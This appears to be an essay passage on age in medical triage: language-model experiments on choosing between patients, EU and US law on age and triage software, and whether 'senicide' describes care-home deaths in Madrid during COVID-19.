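A natural next experiment is to describe a 45-year-old and a 78-year-old with the same life expectancy after treatment and give the model the option of a lottery. Hosseini and colleagues did not test age and warn that their findings may not extend to it. Models would draw lots, as van Ark wanted, if they treat age as they treat past smoking, but would choose the younger patient if they treat age as a legitimate reason for preferring one patient. The shifts that Gibson and colleagues found suggest that age itself still affects some models' choices, but those models could not choose to draw lots.

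Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, also found that models lean towards equality. They wrote 208 cases about rare diseases with the help of GPT-4.1 and asked 11 models to choose between two defensible actions, each of which served a different ethical principle. All 11 chose justice more often than any other principle, in 57 to 70 percent of the cases that offered it. Equal distribution of resources accounted for the largest share of these choices, and models gave less weight to who needed treatment most.

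However, "justice" covers different kinds of choice. Under equal distribution, Zhao and colleagues included the question of whether a therapy costing $2 million a year takes too large a share of a limited budget. A model that chooses equal distribution may therefore be refusing one patient an expensive drug for the sake of the others, rather than drawing lots between two people who need the same bed. An old patient would benefit from the lottery but might be refused the drug.

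The patient's age had a small association with the principle that models chose, but this reveals almost nothing about old people, because the analysis grouped patients only as infants, children or adults and so put people over 65 with 20-year-olds. The type of decision-maker had a much stronger association. In the three GPT models analysed, the odds of putting the patient's own wishes first were almost six times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. Some of that difference may come from the cases themselves, because the researchers compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within the same case.

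### From invented patients to hospitals

No published account describes a hospital letting a language model decide who gets a ventilator, an intensive care bed or an organ. Researchers who test models on such choices tend to discourage using them this way. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), for example, includes an ethics statement against using them for real medical decisions, and for organs in particular. The formulas that already ration livers and nursing care are not language models.

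Short invented cases are a good way to find out what a model does when it has little other information. They let researchers change one word and keep everything else the same, a controlled experiment that hospital records seldom allow. They also show how easily an answer changes with the order of the patients or the length of the conversation, which a hospital would need to know before relying on any model.

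Experiments that use three-line patient descriptions are a poor guide to how often old patients would lose a bed. Age may matter less among the hundreds of facts in a real record. Or it may matter more, because the record also contains proxies for age, such as a care-home address, that an experiment leaves out if it changes only the word "older". A doctor might also overrule the model's advice, or follow it more closely than they should.

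Staff are more likely to use a language model for notes, diagnosis or a first opinion than for allocation, and its treatment of age could matter there too. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested six models that listen to a patient's voice and recommend whether to operate. Four models' recommendations varied significantly with the patient's apparent age. The widest gap was 11.8 percentage points, in a model that recommended surgery for 73.5 percent of elderly patients. When the models reasoned step by step, the average gap shrank from 4.9 points to 3.7, but the number of models with a gap rose from four to five. Nothing was scarce in this test, but an old patient who is never recommended for surgery would never reach the waiting list, much as many of Madrid's care-home residents never reached a hospital.

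*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave biased answers to a substantial proportion of questions about the end of life, including pain relief and access to care, and that age was one source of the bias. The questions were chosen to provoke biased answers, so the proportion would be lower in ordinary use.

Emergency departments are the closest setting to real triage in this research. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that language models predicted how urgent a patient was much better than older machine-learning methods. However, the models tended to avoid assigning the most urgent level, and many favoured some demographic groups. A larger study from New York's Mount Sinai medical school tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount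 Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, the models recommended scans more often for richer patients than for poorer patients with the same symptoms. The team's next step was to pilot AI in clinical settings.

A hospital could avoid part of the problem by asking a model to apply the hospital's own triage rules instead of asking it who deserves the bed. Staff could then check the model's answers against those rules. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* tests models in roughly this way, with questions based on the triage systems doctors use after disasters. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites a finding that commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude tended to err by giving patients more care than the situation called for. In a real shortage, that extra care would be taken from other patients.

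Another safeguard is to have a second model review the first one's decisions. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), which tests this arrangement in a simulated disaster, warns that it can create a false sense of safety if the reviewer is not truly independent or has time to check only a few decisions. Using two copies of the same model would be the worst case, since a reviewer that also prefers the younger patient would be unlikely to flag the bias.

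## Laws on age in medical allocation software

Researchers' warnings against letting language models allocate scarce treatment are not legally binding, and the laws that do apply differ between the European Union and the United States. EU rules govern how a company builds a triage program and how a hospital supervises it. US rules ban hospitals from discriminating by age, with or without software.

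### Triage software under the EU's AI Act

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a fixed list of uses as high-risk. One entry covers software that assesses emergency calls, dispatches ambulances, police or firefighters, or triages emergency patients. The lawmakers' reason, given in the preamble, is that such systems make decisions in "very critical situations for the life and health of persons".

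The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that companies may sell high-risk systems that meet certain requirements. A company cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a doctor approve each result, because the category depends on the system's purpose. UnitedHealth's defence that doctors, not nH Predict, make the decisions would therefore not help a triage company in Europe. Systems that perform minor or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people, which a program that predicts a patient's health almost certainly does.

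According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft guidelines expressly include a program that prioritises patients in an emergency department, but not tools that manage appointments or transcribe emergency calls. Software that allocates ventilators in a pandemic would probably count as emergency triage too, though the examples mostly concern patients who are first asking for help. A scheme like Britain's liver ranking probably would not count.

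The company that makes a high-risk system must look for risks and reduce them for as long as the system is in use. The training data must represent the patients the system will assess, and the company must check the data for bias. Records from hospitals that seldom admit very old people to intensive care, like the three in Sweden, would be a poor source. The system must keep records automatically, and a person must be able to override it. Designers must allow for people's tendency to trust computers too readily, as the radiologists did when they accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms.

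Hospitals must also assign trained staff to supervise the system, keep its records for at least six months and tell patients that they are using it. Before first using the system, public hospitals must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

None of these duties was yet in force for triage systems in December 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under the transitional rules, reprinted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already on the market are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

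The same regulation makes it easier to test for bias. EU law restricts the use of health data, and until July 2026 only the makers of high-risk systems had special permission to use it to detect bias. Hospitals now have this permission too, under strict safeguards. Age is not specially protected data, but a hospital needs medical records to compare old and young patients with equal prospects.

### The American law of 1975 and its exceptions

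The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bans age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include almost every American hospital. It protects people of all ages, so a 30-year-old could complain about a formula that favoured the old.

The Act has a broad exception for programmes that need to use age to operate normally. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1982) set four conditions. Age must stand in for some other characteristic, the programme must need to know that characteristic, age must be a reasonable measure of it, and measuring it directly in each person must be impractical. A vaccination campaign that starts with people over 65 could meet all four, because it would be impractical to test the immune system of everyone in a city. Under the government-wide rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1979), the organisation that receives the money must prove that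 an exception applies.

The Act also exempts age criteria that an elected legislature has written into a statute to decide who receives a benefit, according to *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Age in Programs or Activities* from HHS, the federal health department. Congress can therefore open Medicare to people at 65, and a state legislature might be able to enact an age rule that a hospital committee could not adopt by itself.

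### Complaints about state triage plans in 2020

In March 2020 the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program complained to HHS about the state's 2010 ventilator guidelines, and groups in other states made similar complaints. On 28 March the department's Office for Civil Rights warned that hospitals could not give disabled or older people the lowest priority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*.

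Alabama withdrew the guidelines within two weeks. Bricker Graydon's *OCR issues bulletin on civil rights laws during public health emergency* quotes the objection of the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) to "blunt age categorizations", which could deny an older person life-saving care without any individual assessment. In HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the office called the agreement the first enforcement action since its March warning.

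Connecticut, Pennsylvania and Tennessee followed by the end of June. Tennessee stopped counting patients' long-term life expectancy and told doctors to consider only the risk of imminent death, according to HealthLeaders. This probably mattered more to old patients than removing an age limit would have, because even healthy old people have fewer years left to live. Italy's doctors made much the same change in January 2021. HHS had announced the seventh agreement, with Utah, in August 2020 (*OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care*, 2020).

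The office did not require states to ignore age. The Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) explains that the office wanted doctors to assess each patient individually, using clinical factors that could include age.

These cases changed written plans, but there is no evidence here that a hospital had refused anyone a ventilator under the old ones. The states agreed to revise their plans without going to court, and the office closed the Tennessee case without finding the state liable. The agreements show what federal officials objected to in 2020, but no judge has confirmed the officials' reading of the law.

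### The 2024 rule on decision tools

The complaints also led to a rule about software. According to the National Law Review, potential bias in the states' pandemic plans prompted the Office for Civil Rights to include AI in its proposed rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health care, and its ban on age discrimination relies on the 1975 Act.

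HHS issued the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). It covers "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts and scoring sheets as well as AI. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* bans health providers from using these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use variables that measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

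HHS wrote that race was highly suspect as an input, but that age was more likely to have a sound clinical purpose. A hospital that uses the 4C score therefore has to know that the score includes age and consider the risk, but it does not have to stop using the score.

The law firm DLA Piper (2024) points out that the government now counts Medicare payments as federal money for this purpose, so the rule covers many doctors whom earlier rules did not. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. It is unclear how actively the government enforces it.

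### The World Health Organization and the United Nations

In February 2022 the World Health Organization warned in a policy brief, *Ageism in artificial intelligence for health*, that AI could worsen discrimination against old people in health care. The main risks are that developers will train systems on data that include too few old people and will build their own assumptions about old age into the design. WHO wants old people to help design these systems and to have a right to contest their decisions. It also wants development teams to include a wider range of ages.

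The brief advises governments and companies, and nobody can sue a hospital for ignoring it. It recommends collecting more data from old people, but this would help only partly with triage, because the data missing there is on old patients who received intensive care.

A binding treaty on older people's rights is at an early stage. Most existing human rights treaties ban discrimination by race or sex but do not mention age. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *UN opens talks on first treaty to protect older people's rights* reports that the many deaths of old people from COVID-19 helped campaigners to get formal talks. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group in April 2025, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Much of the debate concerned mandatory retirement.

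Brazil is due to chair the group in 2027 and hopes to have a first full draft treaty that October, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *8th Meeting, 1st session of the Intergovernmental Working Group on Older Persons*. Several delegations thought the timetable too tight. In a parliamentary answer on 4 December, the British government said only that it was "open in principle" to a treaty (UK Parliament, *Human Rights*, 2026). Even if the talks go well, a treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it, so it is unlikely to affect triage software for some years.

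### Two imagined programs

Suppose a hospital can choose between two programs for allocating ventilators. The survival program estimates each patient's chance of leaving hospital alive from age, oxygen level, kidney function and earlier illnesses, and ranks patients by the result. The age-limit program does the same but first removes everyone over 75. Tomas, the otherwise healthy 78-year-old with pneumonia, might come fourth on the survival program's list, but the age-limit program would exclude him.

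The AI Act would permit the survival program, subject to the duties that start in December 2027, and does not expressly ban the age-limit program. The company would have to check for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, but the EU's directive against age discrimination covers employment, not health care. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans age discrimination more generally, but it binds national governments only when they apply EU law. A public hospital would have to consider Tomas's exclusion in its assessment of fundamental rights. Whether it could use the age-limit program would depend largely on national law.

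A program that simply rejected everyone over 75 might fall outside the AI Act, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. That crude rule would then be less regulated than a model that weighs age against a patient's other characteristics.

American law separates the two programs more clearly. The survival program probably meets the 1975 Act's four conditions. The last is the most doubtful, since doctors can measure organ function and frailty directly. But Hermsen and colleagues improved on SOFA by adding age, which suggests that age reflects some weakness that the score does not measure. The 2024 rule would require the hospital to know that the program uses age and to reduce any risk of discrimination.

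The age-limit program would very likely fail. A doctor can examine Tomas and find that he is healthy, so the hospital does not need to guess his health from his age. HHS objected to Alabama's guidelines for this reason.

A hospital could not use the fair innings argument to defend the age limit. To meet the first condition, it must use age as a measure of something else, such as the chance of survival, but defenders of fair innings think age matters in itself. "Years already lived" would not count as something else, because it is the same thing as age. The Dutch doctors' plan to break ties by age group would have the same problem in an American hospital unless a legislature had enacted it.

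Germany's section 5c, now void, would have barred both programs.

### Proxies, goals and the right to object

American law gives old people much less protection from proxies for age than from age limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions to the rules against age discrimination* (1982), an organisation may use a factor other than age, even if it affects age groups unequally, provided the factor has a direct and substantial relationship to the programme's normal operation. A frailty score that predicts survival would probably qualify. The duty to identify risky tools also applies only to tools that use variables measuring age or another protected trait, and a care-home address does not obviously do so.

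Disability law fills part of this gap. If an American hospital had used Madrid's criteria, residents with dementia or severe dependence could have complained of disability discrimination, which Alberto Reyero warned of in Madrid. A fit 85-year-old turned away only for living in a care home would have a weaker case.

A program's goal gets even less attention. A model that maximises life-years can predict accurately, use representative data and keep perfect records, and still put nearly every old patient last. The AI Act's requirements apply to a system in light of its intended purpose, which the company defines, so they offer little basis for objecting to that purpose. In the United States, HHS persuaded Tennessee to stop using long-term life expectancy, but that agreement covered only one state, and the 2024 rule does not specify which goal hospitals should choose.

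Patients also have little chance to object in time. Under the 1975 Act, someone like Tomas would first have to complain to HHS, which normally sends the dispute to mediation for up to 60 days. He could sue only after HHS had ruled for the hospital or 180 days had passed, and he would have to give 30 days' notice. In Europe, the AI Act will let patients ask a hospital to explain the system's part in a decision and complain to the national authority. Neither step delays the decision, and a patient who needs a ventilator may have only hours to live.

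The complaints of 2020 worked because advocacy groups challenged published plans before hospitals had to use them. Madrid's criteria appeared only once the emergency had begun, so relatives had nothing to challenge beforehand. The AI Act should help a little, since companies will have to enter high-risk systems in a public EU database with a short description of the data each system uses. A group representing old people could check whether a triage program uses age, though the entry would not show how much weight age gets.

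## Where the comparison with deliberate killing holds and where it fails

Writers have applied the word "senicide" to the pandemic since 2020. The word implies that somebody wanted old people to die. Someone who files a discrimination complaint, as people did against American state triage plans, does not have to prove that.

### Who has made the comparison, and who rejects it

In a 2020 column for *The Boston Globe*, the historian Niall Ferguson defined senicide as "the deliberate murder of the elderly". He predicted that this rare word would soon become familiar, because Western countries were mismanaging the pandemic and a great many old people would "die before their time". Deaths from mismanagement are not deliberate murder, so they do not meet his definition.

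Some public comment gave critics reason to use such words. CounterPunch's *COVID in the Web Of Generations* (2020) quotes Jeremy Warner, an economics columnist at the *Daily Telegraph*, who wrote that the pandemic might bring a mild long-term economic benefit by "disproportionately culling elderly dependents". *Covid-19—an oblique view on who shall live and who shall die* (Smith, 2020), posted on the *BMJ*'s blog on 1 April 2020, discusses the pandemic's choices through a play about a Nazi doctor.

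Academics used the comparison too. *Modern Senicide in the Face of a Pandemic*, by Xiaoling Xiang and her colleagues, analysed 82,893 tweets about older people and COVID-19 from the first months of 2020. *Modern Ubasute* (Xiang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) presented the same results under the name of the Japanese legend. In *Does vaccine ageism amount to “gerontocide”?*, a comment *The Lancet* accepted in July 2021, Lloyd-Sherlock, Mckee and colleagues (2021) thought it debatable whether age-based triage was ageist, let alone gerontocide. They reserved "gerontocide" for countries that vaccinated younger adults while many old people were still waiting.

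Campaigning writers have been less careful with the comparison. Social Europe's *Neglected, sacrificed* describes older people as "in effect sacrificed", and International Magz's *Genocide against elderly people during COVID* calls the American deaths of 2020–21 both senicide and "social murder". The more common charge is ageism. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Older Adults* collects examples of this charge from nursing and psychology journals, and its subtitle asks whether the policies were "institutionalised ageism or pragmatic policy".

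Others reject the idea of deliberate killing while criticising what happened. Nautilus' *No Country for Old People* (27 May 2020) begins, "Sweden did not set out to kill thousands of its older citizens." It then blames the low value that societies had placed on old people. SEGG's *Residencias de mayores*, a letter of 7 June 2020 on the website of Spain's geriatrics society, rejects the idea most completely. It even denies that Madrid's health service abandoned care home residents, and blames only the coronavirus.

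### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | Death intended? | Act or omission | Consent | Real scarcity? | Anyone else saved? | Age the criterion? | Open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary senicide | Family or community | Yes | Act, or abandonment | Sometimes, often under pressure | In some famines | Sometimes the group | Helplessness more than age | Hardly, except by fleeing |
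| American emergency rooms | Doctor in charge | No | Omission: a weaker attempt | Patient unconscious | Seldom | No | Unwritten, one of several | No, it took minutes |
| Madrid's care homes | Officials and hospital geriatricians | No evidence of it | Omission | Seldom sought | Yes, but private beds were empty | Probably, number unknown | No: dependence and address | Only afterwards, in court |
| Dutch age step | Doctors' federations | No | Omission | No | Expected, never declared | That was the aim | Yes, to break ties | Yes, in parliament beforehand |
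| Reallocation of ventilators | Doctors, if the law allows | No | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | No: prognosis | The rule, but hardly by a sedated patient |
| Ventilator scores | Committees, researchers | No | Omission | No | Simulated | Simulated | In some | Yes, before use |
| British liver score | National formula | No | Omission | To joining the list | Yes | Yes | One of many inputs | The formula, but not one result |
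| nH Predict | Insurer's doctors, or allegedly the forecast | No | Ending payment | No | No | No | No, but most patients are old | Yes, within days |
| Language model tests | The model | No | No real patients | None needed | Invented | Invented | Often, in effect | Not applicable |

Only customary senicide has a clear "yes" in the intention column. Modern institutions compare less well on consent. The old people killed in Labrador had usually asked to die, though possibly under pressure, while few of Madrid's care-home residents had any say in whether they went to hospital.

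### What triage is for

The biggest difference between the two practices is that senicide benefits the family only if the old person dies. A family that wants to stop feeding and nursing an old person gains nothing if that person survives the oil bath. Triage makes a bed available to another patient, and that benefit doesn't depend on anyone's death. If Tomas, the 78-year-old with pneumonia, loses the last bed to Nora and then recovers on an ordinary ward, the hospital has lost nothing. This difference remains even when a triage rule is unfair.

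The defence that another patient was saved works only if somebody else needed the bed, so it does not apply to Timmermans's emergency rooms, nH Predict or Madrid's empty private beds. These cases were still not senicide, because nobody needed the patients to die.

Warner's remark is closer to the logic of senicide than any triage protocol is, because Warner counted the deaths themselves as the benefit. But it was a columnist's aside, and Warner did not propose that anyone cause the deaths.

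### Patients who would have died anyway

Ayuso told Madrid's regional parliament that a gravely ill old person with COVID-19 "was not saved anywhere", La Marea reports. The geriatrics society made the same argument in more detail in its letter. It said that doctors treated some residents in their care homes because a hospital would not have improved their chances. It explained that there was no cure, and that some hospitals had more than 200 people waiting for a ward bed in their emergency departments, a bad place for someone frail. The society added that 10,300 residents did go to hospital between 1 March and 5 June, and that 709 of the 2,226 patients admitted to La Paz, a large Madrid hospital, by 19 April came from care homes.

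The figures from La Paz are good evidence that this hospital had not stopped admitting care home residents. The total of 10,300 has the same weakness as the regional government's figure of 11,200, because it includes the weeks after the worst was over. The lack of a cure is also a weak argument, because oxygen and fluids keep some people alive until they recover, and most transfers in March and April did not end in a death in hospital.

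Even when the patient was beyond saving, the argument does little to separate triage from senicide. An old Inuk whose family left her behind in a famine would probably have died soon too. A short remaining life makes the loss smaller in both cases, but it does not change who caused the death or why. People who are certain to die still need pain relief and someone with them, which many of Madrid's care homes could not provide.

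### What age tells a doctor

*Age in the Time of COVID-19* quotes the ethicist Julian Savulescu and his colleagues, who defend using age: "age itself does not matter; it is the expected length of the benefit." On this view, a doctor who prefers Nora does so to save as many years of life as possible, using age as a quick way to estimate them, and not because of any opinion about old people.

Age also predicts whether a patient will survive at all, as Hermsen and colleagues found among patients on life support. The "useless stage" in Simmons's sources also had a factual basis, since a person who could not walk was a burden on a travelling band. But that stage was defined by what old people could still do for others, whereas a triage score estimates what treatment can do for the patient, which a hospital can legitimately consider.

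Doctors do not always use age so carefully. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* also lists cases in ordinary medicine where doctors attribute an old patient's physical symptoms to mental decline, or recommend surgery less often for old patients without objective proof that it would be futile. In these cases, doctors rely on age instead of examining the patient to get the information.

### Vaccines for the oldest first

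Britain gave the old the first vaccines, which officials would hardly have done if they had regarded them as already lost. *Advice on priority groups for COVID-19 vaccination* (2020), from the government's advisers on the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, put residents of care homes for older adults and their carers first. People of 80 and over and frontline health and social care workers were second, and people of 75 and over were third. The fourth group was people of 70 and over and younger people whose illnesses made them extremely vulnerable, and the fifth was everyone else of 65 and over. The remaining groups were people aged 16 to 64 with other risky conditions, then those of 60 and over, 55 and over, and 50 and over.

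The committee based this order on how many people in each group doctors would have to vaccinate to prevent one death. The risk of dying rose exponentially with age, and the nine groups together accounted for about 99 percent of preventable deaths. Extremely vulnerable people under 70 ranked with those aged 70 to 74 because their risk was about the same. The committee also expected an age-based programme to be easier to run and to reach more people. For the second phase, JCVI again prioritised by age, starting with people in their forties.

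Its modelling found that vaccinating the oldest first would save the most quality-adjusted life years as well as the most lives, even though counting life-years favours the young for ventilators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that COVID-19 would kill 70 of 10,000 unvaccinated people like Tomas, who would otherwise live another nine years, and two of 10,000 like Nora, who would live another 35. A perfect vaccine would save 630 years of life in the first group and 70 in the second. The old should come first for the vaccine because their much higher risk of death outweighs the fewer years each of them would lose. Officials could therefore put old people last for ventilators and first for vaccines without changing their goal or their opinion of anyone.

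*The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation* (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020) sets out the compromise that the United States chose. Residents of long-term care facilities and health workers came first for vaccination, followed by people aged 75 and over and about 30 million frontline workers such as firefighters, teachers and grocery staff. People aged 65 to 74 had to wait for the next phase, although 188 in every 100,000 of them had already died of COVID-19, compared with 719 in every 100,000 people aged 75 and over. The committee wanted to limit disruption to society as well as deaths, and noted that many essential workers belonged to ethnic minorities that the virus had hit hard. It approved the plan by 13 votes to 1.

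Vaccine priority for the old is only partial evidence of respect for them. The young had to wait some weeks or months for protection that most of them needed less, whereas Nora might die if Tomas gets the ventilator. Vaccinating the old first also protected hospitals from being overwhelmed. The practice was not universal either. Lloyd-Sherlock and colleagues reported that India was vaccinating more people under 45 than over 60, although about half the over-60s had not had a dose. The Philippines had fully vaccinated 8.5 percent of people aged 60 and over by 29 June 2021, when its programme was already turning to working-age adults.

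India has far more people under 45 than over 60, so the first comparison is weak evidence by itself. The fact that half of the over-60s were unvaccinated is stronger evidence, although some of them may have refused or been hard to reach. Lloyd-Sherlock and colleagues write that governments mainly justified these choices by citing economic need and portraying old people as unproductive burdens. If that is right, the reasoning resembles senicide more closely than triage does, because it ranks people by usefulness when ranking them by risk would have saved more lives. It still lacks the intention to kill, so "gerontocide" seems too strong even here.

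### Software and intention

The British liver score pushed younger patients down the list, although nobody wanted that result and the score has no intentions. The language models in the kidney experiments usually chose the younger patient, but nothing in those experiments suggests that they were trying to cause the older patient's death. It would therefore be inaccurate to call such systems senicidal.

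The people who design and use a program do have intentions. Somebody chose the liver score's five-year limit and, according to STAT, naviHealth's 1 percent target. Those people can foresee harm, or ignore reports of it, and they are responsible in the usual way even though the program itself has no intentions.

### Reclassification and low expectations

The comparison is more useful for understanding what happens before care is refused. In Glascock's account, people first decided that someone had become decrepit and then withdrew food, care or protection. Simmonds describes a similar order of events in Britain. She argues that old people were already living a "bare life", the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's term for a life stripped of political protection, before the pandemic brought do-not-resuscitate orders, unsafe hospital discharges and refused transfers.

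Public discussion moved in the same direction. *Othering and Deprioritizing Older Adults' Lives* traces the phrase "only old people die" through Norway, Italy and the United States. In Xiang's study, 11.5 percent of the tweets implied that old people's lives were worth less, or played down the pandemic because it mostly harmed them. Ageist content peaked at 53 percent on 11 March, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. *Age discrimination seen @Twitter during #COVID19 pandemic* (Wadley, 2020) reports that a rise in tweets about who was at risk was followed, as soon as a day later, by a rise in tweets that dismissed the danger or devalued the old, which suggests that learning the old were in most danger made some people care less.

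This shows an attitude among Twitter users, who did not run hospitals, but not that the attitude decided who got a bed. The category also combines contempt with mere complacency. Other tweets asked whether people would be so keen to end the lockdown if the virus were killing children. During the vaccine rollout, *Using Twitter to Understand COVID-19 Vaccine-Related Ageism During the Pandemic* found victim-blaming and hate speech against older people, yet many rich countries vaccinated them first. Reclassification probably does the most harm where staff decide quickly and without a published rule, as they did in the American emergency rooms.

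Low expectations can then become self-fulfilling, as they did in those rooms and as they can in a model trained on hospital records. Patients may also come to share them. *There is nothing new under the sun* cites research in which telling old people that they were unfit or vulnerable impaired their performance. Those who thought badly of their own ageing were also more likely to fall ill and die early, though this may be partly because illness makes people think badly of ageing. But a woman of 82 who has heard for weeks that the virus kills people like her might well wait too long to call an ambulance.

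### Decisions that nobody owned

The people responsible for senicide could usually be identified. In a Tamil village, the relatives who give the oil bath know it is meant to kill. Responsibility for what happened in Madrid's care homes is much harder to assign, because Mur, the geriatricians and the health minister gave conflicting accounts of the protocol.

The same thing happened elsewhere in Spain. *«No murieron, los dejaron morir»* (Bofill-Poch and Márquez Porras, 2024) draws on interviews with 115 people in Madrid, Catalonia and the Basque Country, including relatives and care-home managers. It describes a protocol, adopted by Catalonia's emergency medical service in March 2020, that used age as a criterion and referred to limiting treatment for people over 80. According to the paper, hospital managers decided in practice whom to admit, and some refused everyone who came from a care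 home. A resident could therefore be refused because of a regional rule, a hospital's private policy or one doctor's judgement, and the family might never learn which.

The letter on the geriatrics society's site blames a single virus, a little like the way corn mush is blamed for the killing in the Serbian legend of lapot. Unlike the corn, the virus did kill people. But identifying the virus explains only the cause of death, and the relatives were asking who had decided that their parents should not go to hospital.

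Software can give people another way to avoid responsibility. If naviHealth's account of its staff is accurate, neither the coordinators nor the doctors have to answer for a forecast that moves the next review earlier.

### Shortages that somebody chose

A band that ran out of food in winter had usually not chosen the shortage, but some of the scarcity in 2020 had longer-standing and more political causes. Bofill-Poch and Márquez Porras point out that Spain passed a law on care for dependent people in 2006 and then failed to fund it properly after the 2008 financial crisis. Understaffing, insecure jobs and management for profit followed. By March 2021, Spain had officially counted 30,134 care-home deaths with confirmed or suspected COVID-19, about 40 percent of all its COVID-19 deaths.

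Marea de Residencias, one of the relatives' groups that later asked for the citizens' commission, formed in 2019, before the pandemic, to protest against mistreatment and poor working conditions in Madrid's homes. The geriatrics society's letter defends what doctors did but partly supports these complaints. Its writer believes that the great majority of homes had not strengthened their medical teams as residents became more ill, probably because the rules did not require it.

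No country could keep enough intensive care beds ready for every possible epidemic, so a shortage of beds does not prove neglect. But care home residents need nurses and oxygen in ordinary years too. If a government has saved money on those for a decade, the lack of capacity in March 2020 was real but is a poor excuse. In this respect, the modern cases can look worse than senicide during a famine on the tundra.

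### Whether the word makes honest debate harder

There is a serious case against using "senicide" even as a comparison. Triage rules are better when the people who write them say openly what they are doing, and doctors who expect to be accused of killing the old have a reason to be vague. The English summary of SIAARTI's March 2020 advice, for example, left out the sentence about an age limit that critics attacked as discrimination. The omission may have been a coincidence, but the incentive to avoid such criticism is clear. Madrid's protocol named no age limit, yet it kept more old people from care than the Dutch doctors' age step, which was published, debated in parliament and never used.

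Accusers who use the word "senicide" also have to prove intent, which they will usually fail to do, and the accused can then seem to have been acquitted. Madrid's government cites the closed court cases as if they had cleared it, although most of them did not settle whether the criteria were discriminatory. Denial of the duty to give assistance, a charge quoted in La Marea's (2024) report on the citizens' commission, fits the facts better. It is a crime in Spain and does not require anyone to have wanted a death.

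The word is also unfair to many of the staff. The letter on the geriatrics society's site describes liaison geriatricians working 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and calls for "less noise and more reflection". People accused of this tend to defend everything they did, including what they might otherwise regret.

Mild words can make large numbers of deaths sound like an administrative difficulty. Lloyd-Sherlock and colleagues admit that talk of state-sanctioned gerontocide may seem shrill, then ask, "But how else should we describe what is happening?" Glascock also found that a society can honour its elders and still abandon those it considers decrepit, which gives people who write triage rules a reason to distrust a hospital's assurance that it respects the old.

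The objection seems right to reject the accusation of killing but wrong to reject the history, because a triage committee can learn from the ethnography without anyone calling its members killers. For Madrid, the relatives' slogan, "They didn't die, they were left to die," which Bofill-Poch and Márquez Porras took as their title, is a better description than killing. The first half is not literally true, and the second half will not be true of every resident. But the slogan accuses people of failing to help, which a court or an inquiry can check by asking who requested an ambulance, who refused it and what care the home could give instead.
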